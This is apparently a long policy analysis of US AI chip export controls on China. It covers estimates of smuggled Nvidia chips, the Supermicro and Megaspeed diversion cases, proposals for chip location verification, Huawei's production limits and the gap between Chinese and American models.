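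The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip export licences. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that would let Congress review and block individual chip sales, as it can with arms exports. Senator Jim Banks had the bill added to the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal reports that it would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the final defence package, which had not passed by 4 December.

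The 18-month ban would change little at first, because BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips and the ban would leave the H200 under case-by-case review. But the H200 was also under a presumption of denial until Trump decided to allow sales, and BIS changed its policy five weeks later. If the ban became law, a president who wanted to allow Blackwell sales would have to wait for it to expire or ask Congress to change it.

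## How many restricted chips reach China anyway

Chinese companies also get restricted chips without a licence, mostly through businesses in other countries that buy the chips and pass them on. Nobody can count these chips directly. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit precision. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

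By Epoch's figures, about three-quarters of this computing power arrived in 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, shipped in large numbers that year, and the H20 letter of April 2025 cut off the best legal alternative.

### Counting from both ends

Epoch estimated the total in two ways, from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale inside China.

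To estimate diversion, Epoch listed the cases it could find in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90 percent of that comes from two cases, one involving the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and investigators have detected.

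That share is a guess. Epoch used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It estimated that about 530,000 H100 equivalents had been diverted, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A total of 530,000 H100e at a 25 percent detection rate implies roughly 130,000 H100e of known smuggling after the discounts. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million H100e at a 10 percent detection rate, or about 165,000 at 80 percent. The detection rate therefore matters more than anything in the case list, and there is little evidence about which rate is right. It could be well above 25 percent if a few huge schemes dominate the trade, because billions of dollars' worth of servers are hard to hide, or far lower if small traders dominate.

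Epoch made its resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Sellers are fairly visible because they need customers, and selling the chips is legal in China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gave about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

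The two results overlap a good deal, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not independent because five cases appear in both sets of evidence. The Financial Times also reported that over $1 billion in smuggled chips was sold in about three months of 2025. Some of those chips may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

### How the estimates compare

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 restricted chips reaching China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered those data patchy and probably unreliable.

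*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 193,500 to 1.345 million. The total adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised the 2025 estimate by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

The three estimates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work. They also count the chips differently. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, but CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, so Epoch converts the CNAS figure to about 103,000 H100e. In its own model, Epoch assumed that about a sixth of the chips were A100s.

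The smuggled share of China's computing power also depends on how much China bought legally or made itself. Epoch says its known smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter of that amount, which implies that the legal and domestic supply is roughly 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's figures are 460,000 for legal purchases and 904,000 for domestic chips.

| Estimate through 2025 | Smuggled (H100e) | Legal and domestic (H100e) | Smuggled share of total |
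|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 452,000 | 1.36 million | 25% |

Smuggling probably supplied between a fifth and just over half of the AI computing power inside China, and a quarter to a third is the most reasonable central guess. These shares don't count the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo as smuggled. ChinaTalk's domestic total includes about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips, and counting the ones made with those dies as smuggled would raise the share.

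The smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number of legal ones. Epoch notes that resellers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. ChinaTalk doubts that some of the chips work well in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, although other engineers may be able to fix many problems.

### What the customs records add

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch's smuggling estimate, but the customs data don't depend on press reports or a guessed detection rate.

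Smuggling could produce this kind of gap. A trader has a reason to disguise restricted servers when they leave Malaysia but much less reason to do so when they arrive in China, where selling them is legal.

The sixfold difference could also have innocent explanations. Customs agencies usually record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Malaysia's figures may also leave out goods that only pass through, and China may classify the same equipment differently. Freight and insurance, which import values normally include, are far too small to explain the difference. Many of the servers may contain ordinary processors that need no licence.

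If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the prices in Epoch's case list, it would represent about 130,000 to 210,000 H100e. That would be well within Epoch's estimate, but it can't be added to the known cases because some servers may be counted in both. A gap that appeared only after the controls tightened would be stronger evidence than a two-year total.

Malaysian seizures show that some traders make false declarations. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 server units worth about S$16.7 million that were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second falsely declared shipment in October. Both shipments were bound for another Asian destination.

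Public records of individual shipments show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1 percent of the gap in the Malaysian data. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

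### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro over servers that had gone to an intermediary company in Southeast Asia. They allege that between 2024 and 2025 the defendants conspired to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China.

The amount that reached China is less certain. According to Epoch, the March indictment gave a figure for only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025, but prosecutors also alleged that most of the servers the intermediary ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth got there.

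Prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, on 8 December. They allege that he financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated shipments to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The table shows the status of the case on that day.

| Person or company | Status |
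|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former Supermicro sales manager | Charged, at large |
| Ting-Wei Sun, a former Supermicro contractor | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Shuwei Shao, head of a Chinese electronics company | Charged, at large |
| Supermicro | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | Not charged |

Sun has pleaded guilty, but no court has ruled on the allegations against the other three defendants. Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process and said it had blocked Megaspeed from its business since February 2025.

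### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and quickly became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch based its figure of 50,000 chips possibly diverted to China on the difference. The missing chips could also have been in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

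Epoch had treated Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case as separate companies with different suppliers, but prosecutors allege in the December indictment that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf. If Epoch counted the same chips twice, its total for known cases could fall from 282,000 H100e to as low as 171,000. But the indictment makes it more likely that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, which Epoch had treated as doubtful.

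The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, Singaporean officers and agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

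Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in Daily Maverick, links the resignation to revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy. The woman was Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had left Megaspeed by then. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The resignation is not evidence that Nvidia knew of any diversion. The December indictment does not name Alice Huang.

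Nvidia had long played down smuggling. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and pointed out that the company's newest systems were enormous and heavy. This argument is reasonable for a rack of 72 chips, but less reasonable for an ordinary eight-chip server. Nvidia has also argued that data centres built from smuggled products are a losing proposition because it gives them no service or support.

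In early December 2026, Jensen Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. After the new indictment a few days later, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. It had already delayed its quarterly report to examine possible export-control violations and review its disclosures. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that it has systems to comply with US rules.

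### Where the duty to inquire worked and failed

Both cases involved chips well above the limits in ECCN 3A090. But until November 2026, an unlisted company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could generally buy such chips without a licence, unless the seller knew that they would be sent on to China. In practice, whether these sales needed a licence depended on a judgement about the customer, as it does under a catch-all rule, even though the chips were listed.

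Suppliers did sometimes act on that judgement. Supermicro cut off Megaspeed four months before Nvidia did, and BIS at some point put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary. But Nvidia added Megaspeed to its "no sell" list only after the government asked for records. Most of BIS's published red flags concern what a seller can find out about a single customer, and Nvidia could see for itself that Megaspeed was an unusually large new customer.

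If the allegations against the Supermicro defendants are true, the compliance system failed because people inside the company worked against it. A duty to inquire does little when the person answering the compliance team's questions is part of the scheme, although that person can still be prosecuted.

Site visits have limits too, because inspectors can be deceived and can't know where the servers will be later. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators used "dummy" servers to pass inspections after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). In another case on Epoch's list, Nvidia staff had to inspect a $120 million order because of its size, yet Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips as diverted.

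The government could have acted on Megaspeed sooner by sending its suppliers an "is informed" letter, but the departments did not mention one in their account of the investigation. They may have had a good reason not to send one, because a letter can warn a suspect while agents are still gathering evidence. But chips may keep leaving while the agents wait.

### Few officers and larger penalties

BIS has a small staff for this work. Its export control officers, posted abroad, check whether goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. Around 2023, it reportedly had a single officer covering both Southeast Asia and Australia.

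CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS devoted about $55 million of its $191 million budget to enforcement. Smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal 2026, and CNAS argued that fines would probably cover the increase. It also recommended rewarding whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. Rewards could help in cases like Supermicro's, where colleagues may notice things that an outside inspector cannot.

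Prosecutors have become more active. By 17 November 2026, the government had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. It also said that monetary penalties in export-control cases had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. That comparison covers all goods, not just chips, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase.

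FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, called the March indictment a major success for law enforcement. The indictment probably disrupted one of the largest smuggling operations yet found. But the charges came about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, and two of the four defendants are out of reach of American authorities. Most of the sellers inside China that Epoch tried to count are also beyond the reach of American law.

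### Could the chips report their own location?

CNAS recommends location verification, which would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in the hardware. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the answer within 5 milliseconds of sending the challenge. Even at the speed of light, a signal can travel only 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be no more than 750 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

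A slow response doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also slow responses. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't find a missing one.

This would still have been useful in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia could have queried all 136,000 GPUs and investigated those that did not respond, instead of sending staff to count servers. A replica server would fail the check unless someone had extracted a key from a real chip. Some honest owners' chips would fail too, for example because they were switched off or on an isolated network, so someone would still have to follow up on failures.

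As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This reporting duty may matter as much as location verification, because exporters could no longer keep quiet about diversions they discover after a sale.

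CNAS thinks BIS could get much of the same benefit without a new law, by making periodic location checks a condition of export licences. That condition would now cover more buyers, because sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries have generally needed a licence since November 2026.

Nvidia objects to government-mandated controls inside its chips. In August 2025 it said that back doors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The concern is fair for a feature that can disable a chip remotely, but a location check does not need that feature. Nvidia has since voluntarily moved towards monitoring with its Fleet Intelligence software.

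Without a way to disable chips, location checks would mainly shorten the time between a diversion and its discovery, which would let a supplier refuse the next order. The smuggled chips would still work in China. The checks would also help replace Epoch's guessed detection rate with a measured one, at least for new chips, but the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that probably entered China in 2024 and 2025 would remain uncounted.

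## Have the controls limited China's supply of computing power?

China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, and the United States has received 72 percent. These shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* pages, published in October 2026, and are based mainly on customs records and production data. They count chips by where they ended up rather than by who uses them, so a chip in Malaysia that a Beijing laboratory rents doesn't count towards China's 10 percent.

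ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, wherever it is located, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article rounds this to 2.7 million. About 1 million H100e of the total is rented abroad. This is more than the sum of the reported deals because the estimate includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals.

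The difference in definition explains most of the gap between the two sources. The 2.8 million figure is 14 percent of the world total of 20 million H100e, which ChinaTalk took from Epoch. Without the rented chips, the figure is 1.8 million, or 9 percent.

A second ChinaTalk estimate started from demand. By its calculation, running finished models in China takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Chips in service are busy only part of the time, so that implies about 431,000 installed. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 559,000. The author then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which implies that it has bought about 2.8 million H100e.

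The match with the first estimate is weak evidence because it depends on the assumed utilization rate. A rate of 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million. It is also hard to reconcile a severe shortage with four-fifths of the chips being idle, unless many are still in transit, awaiting installation or difficult to use.

A reader of the first article cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that would be about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. It would be half as much if the figure was for 8-bit operations.

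### What Huawei can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September. Their combined computing power will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is therefore under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power.

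Even this may overstate Huawei's computing power, because H100e measures rated speed. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, is rated at about three-quarters of an H100's speed, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got only about 60 percent of an H100's speed from it.

Epoch based its estimate on the memory available for each chip model. The last column below is calculated from the chips' rated speeds, and its total is slightly lower than Epoch's because of rounding.

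| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left over from a stockpile | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of Huawei's computing output this year depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of it from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. Huawei intends its 950PR chip for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers.

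### Memory, density and yield

Memory is currently the tightest limit. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, but Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and delayed much of the control's effect until 2026.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is not ready to fill the gap. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, is usable, compared with around 70 percent at the Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Even so, CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of the year. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under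 its own name without saying who made it. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore prove too high.

Huawei's prices have also risen. By September, it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000, at which a $40,000 Nvidia B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, the B300 offers about six times as much. Export controls are only part of the reason for the increase, because memory is scarce everywhere and even Nvidia plans to put less of it in some chips.

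Density, the number of transistors in each square millimetre, limits how fast a chip of a given size can be. The best mass-production process at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon and come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

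The third limit is yield, the share of chips that work. In mid-2025, reported yields at SMIC were below 50 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of process, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. In a simple model with evenly spread defects:

Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

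In Epoch's example, a process that yields 70 percent on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield 12 percent on an 800-square-millimetre AI die.

This probably explains why Huawei's new flagship, the 950, has smaller dies than the older 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of which TSMC reportedly made. The 950 has two of about 400 and relies much more on SMIC. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the smaller die would have a yield of 35 percent, compared with 18 percent for the larger one. But the 950 is also about a third slower than the 910C in H100e terms, most likely because Huawei lost access to TSMC.

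### What each control does

The ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China does nothing to hold down Huawei's production. Three other sets of controls do that.

| Control | What it limits directly | Likely effect of removing only this control |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Purchases from Nvidia and AMD | More computing power within months, but no more Ascends |
| Foreign foundries | Production of Huawei's designs at TSMC | Denser chips and better yields as soon as TSMC had capacity |
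| High-bandwidth memory | Purchases from Korean and American suppliers | More finished Ascends, up to the limit of SMIC's output |
| Chipmaking equipment | SMIC's density and yield, and CXMT's expansion | Gradual improvement over several years |

The equipment controls also affect memory chips. CXMT is trying to expand despite restrictions on importing critical machines (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). However, the controls are not to blame for the whole manufacturing gap. In the third quarter of 2023, when the broad American equipment controls were only a year old, China had none of the world's capacity for 5-nanometre chips and below (Federal Reserve, 2025), although restrictions on ASML's best machines went back further.

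Epoch's model suggests that the balance between these limits will change. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power, because it would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving it about 100 times ahead overall.

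In that year Huawei would make roughly 1 million H100e, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. It would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output measured by memory bandwidth. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing output.

These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT expands. Epoch assumes that the company's HBM production will rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. In a scenario that is deliberately optimistic about all Chinese memory makers, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would no longer be a trivial amount, but it is still less than Nvidia makes now.

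### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, reaching four times the Ascend 950's speed with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make failures more expensive. If the plan works, the 970 will roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

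After that, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of processor circuits. It is trying the method in phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Many of the tools for bonding the layers are not under US control, so the controls restrict stacking less than they restrict better lithography. But stacking large, hot AI dies is much harder than stacking phone chips, and Nvidia is expected to ship its own stacked chips in 2028.

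Huawei's strongest area is connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system will link up to 8,192. Linking more chips can make weak ones more useful if the software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips. But it doesn't increase the number of chips, and the larger network uses more power and has more parts that can fail.

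### Horinger

Satellite images provide independent but limited evidence of what Huawei has installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for computing. The site has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

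Horinger had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 by early 2028. But the largest American site had already reached 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch's data on the largest data centres, and the record capacity has since doubled every seven months. Horinger was therefore about two years behind when its latest building opened in August 2026, and the gap is growing.

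One site can't show how much computing power China has overall. Epoch doesn't describe Horinger as China's largest site, and Alibaba or ByteDance may have more computing power elsewhere. But Huawei gets first access to its own chips, so Horinger is a reasonable place to look for a very large Ascend cluster.

### How much did the controls cause?

The clearest evidence comes from the period between October 2023 and April 2025, when the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy without a licence. They bought about 1.5 million H20s, which had the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. If they had spent the same money on H100s at two to two and a half times the price, they would have had 600,000 to 750,000 of them, with about three times the computing power. This comparison holds Chinese spending constant, and the Chinese government was not yet blocking Nvidia's chips. The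 loss was mostly in computing power for training, where the H20 is weakest.

The question is harder to answer for 2026. A counterfactual estimate depends on at least four things: how much Chinese companies would have spent, how many chips Nvidia could have supplied, what the Chinese government would have let in, and how many Chinese or smuggled chips the imports would have displaced.

Spending is the most disputed evidence. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, which could mean that Chinese companies never wanted that many chips. McGuire thinks a lack of chips mostly explains the lower spending, because there is little point in funding data centres without chips to put in them. High prices for restricted chips in China support this view. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI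 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower revenue would limit their budgets even without the controls, although more chips might have brought in more revenue.

The two cases below roughly bound the effect of the chip controls alone, so both keep the controls on equipment, memory and foundries in place. For comparison, the actual supply of new computing power inside China in 2026 is probably about 2 million H100e. This estimate assumes 0.9 million from Huawei, 0.2 million from other Chinese designers, 0.5 million from smuggling at last year's rate, 0.1 million from licensed H200s and 0.3 million from Nvidia cards below the thresholds.

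| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of Nvidia's 23 million H100e | One-eighth, in line with current spending | 25 percent, the top of Nvidia's revenue share from China before the controls |
| Nvidia chips bought | 2.9 million H100e | 5.75 million H100e |
| Chinese chips still bought | None | 1.1 million H100e |
| Total new supply | 2.9 million H100e | 6.85 million H100e |
| Shortfall in actual supply | About 30 percent | About 70 percent |

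The shortfall could be smaller than in the low case, which treats American and Chinese cloud companies as Nvidia's only customers. Including others would reduce China's share. Neither case accounts for China's own limits on imports. The United States was prepared to license 750,000 to 1 million H200s, each equal to one H100e, but only about 100,000 seem to have been delivered by late October. The chips China declined could account for most or all of the shortfall in the low case, but for less than a fifth of it in the high case.

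American policy is also partly responsible for that. The Chinese government's distrust of American supply grew partly out of the controls and the reversals over the H20. Without the controls, there might have been no import limits.

Nvidia also couldn't have produced several million extra H100e. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production had become a binding constraint on AI construction worldwide by May 2026. Most chips sold to China would have been diverted from other buyers, so the controls have probably increased American computing power as well as reducing China's.

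Chinese companies offset some of the loss by renting computing power abroad. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million H100e is roughly right, renting replaces a good part of what they couldn't install at home. The controls have reduced the computing power located in China more than the computing power available to Chinese companies.

### Did the controls build a market for Huawei?

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang often argued that the controls forced the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). This is the substitution argument, that buyers cut off from Nvidia strengthen Huawei instead.

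Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen. It was about 90 percent before the controls, and Huang put it at 50 percent in May 2025. It was 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, which gave it a 28 percent share.

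These figures count chips rather than computing power. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it included, or whether the total covered restricted ones such as the B300. If most of the sales Nvidia lost were of H20s, Huawei's extra chips may have added more rated computing power than those H20s would have provided, but less memory bandwidth.

Market share is also a poor measure of capacity. Huawei's 0.88 million H100e is 44 percent of the estimated 2 million that China will gain this year. In the high case above, the same output would be 13 percent of the total. Huawei's share can more than triple without any increase in its output if its competitor's chips disappear from the market. Forecasts such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* are therefore compatible with a continuing shortage.

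The Chinese government wanted to replace Nvidia long before October 2022. Its 2017 plan for AI named hardware as a weak point, and large investment funds and subsidies followed. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. The government now promotes Chinese chips and makes companies seek approval to import Nvidia's. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists these policies, along with the American restrictions, as causes of the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market.

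But official policy had not persuaded many customers to buy Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024, after the controls had begun. So the substitution argument has some merit, because the controls helped bring customers to an industry that the state was funding and promoting.

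The controls have not so far given Huawei the means to serve all its potential customers. It is short of memory, so another thousand customers would mainly push up its prices. Higher prices could still pay for research, and Chinese developers who have to use its Ascend chips may improve CANN, Huawei's programming software, which remains years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. In July 2026, Nvidia still dominated the training of China's most advanced models, even though Chinese chips had passed 50 percent of the market, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

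The chip controls therefore help Huawei by removing its main competitor, but the equipment controls keep it from making enough chips to take full advantage. If the equipment and memory controls weakened while the ban on Nvidia's best chips stayed, Huawei would have a protected market and the capacity to supply it. That is the outcome critics of the chip controls have most reason to fear, and it becomes more likely towards 2030 if CXMT's expansion goes to plan.

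## Have the controls slowed commercial AI models?

In early December 2026 the best Chinese AI model was about three months behind the best American one by one measure, but looked much further behind by another. The three-month figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models across years. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

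Artificial Analysis also compares new releases on its Intelligence Index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Kimi ranked twelfth in the world, and no Chinese model ranked higher.

### Why the measures disagree

Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version, according to 祁. The new tasks exposed weaknesses in the model that the old ones had missed.

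Percentages are even less reliable. For the same two models and the same testing company, the gap is 8 percent on one index and 28 percent on the other. The same caution applies to claims that China has almost caught up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models, even if their abilities differ.

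A lag in days is easier to interpret, but it depends on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Raschka also measures the lag from the first public American model that matched or beat Kimi's score. If that model beat it comfortably, American developers had probably already passed Kimi's level privately, so the method tends to underestimate the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves fitted to each country's releases.

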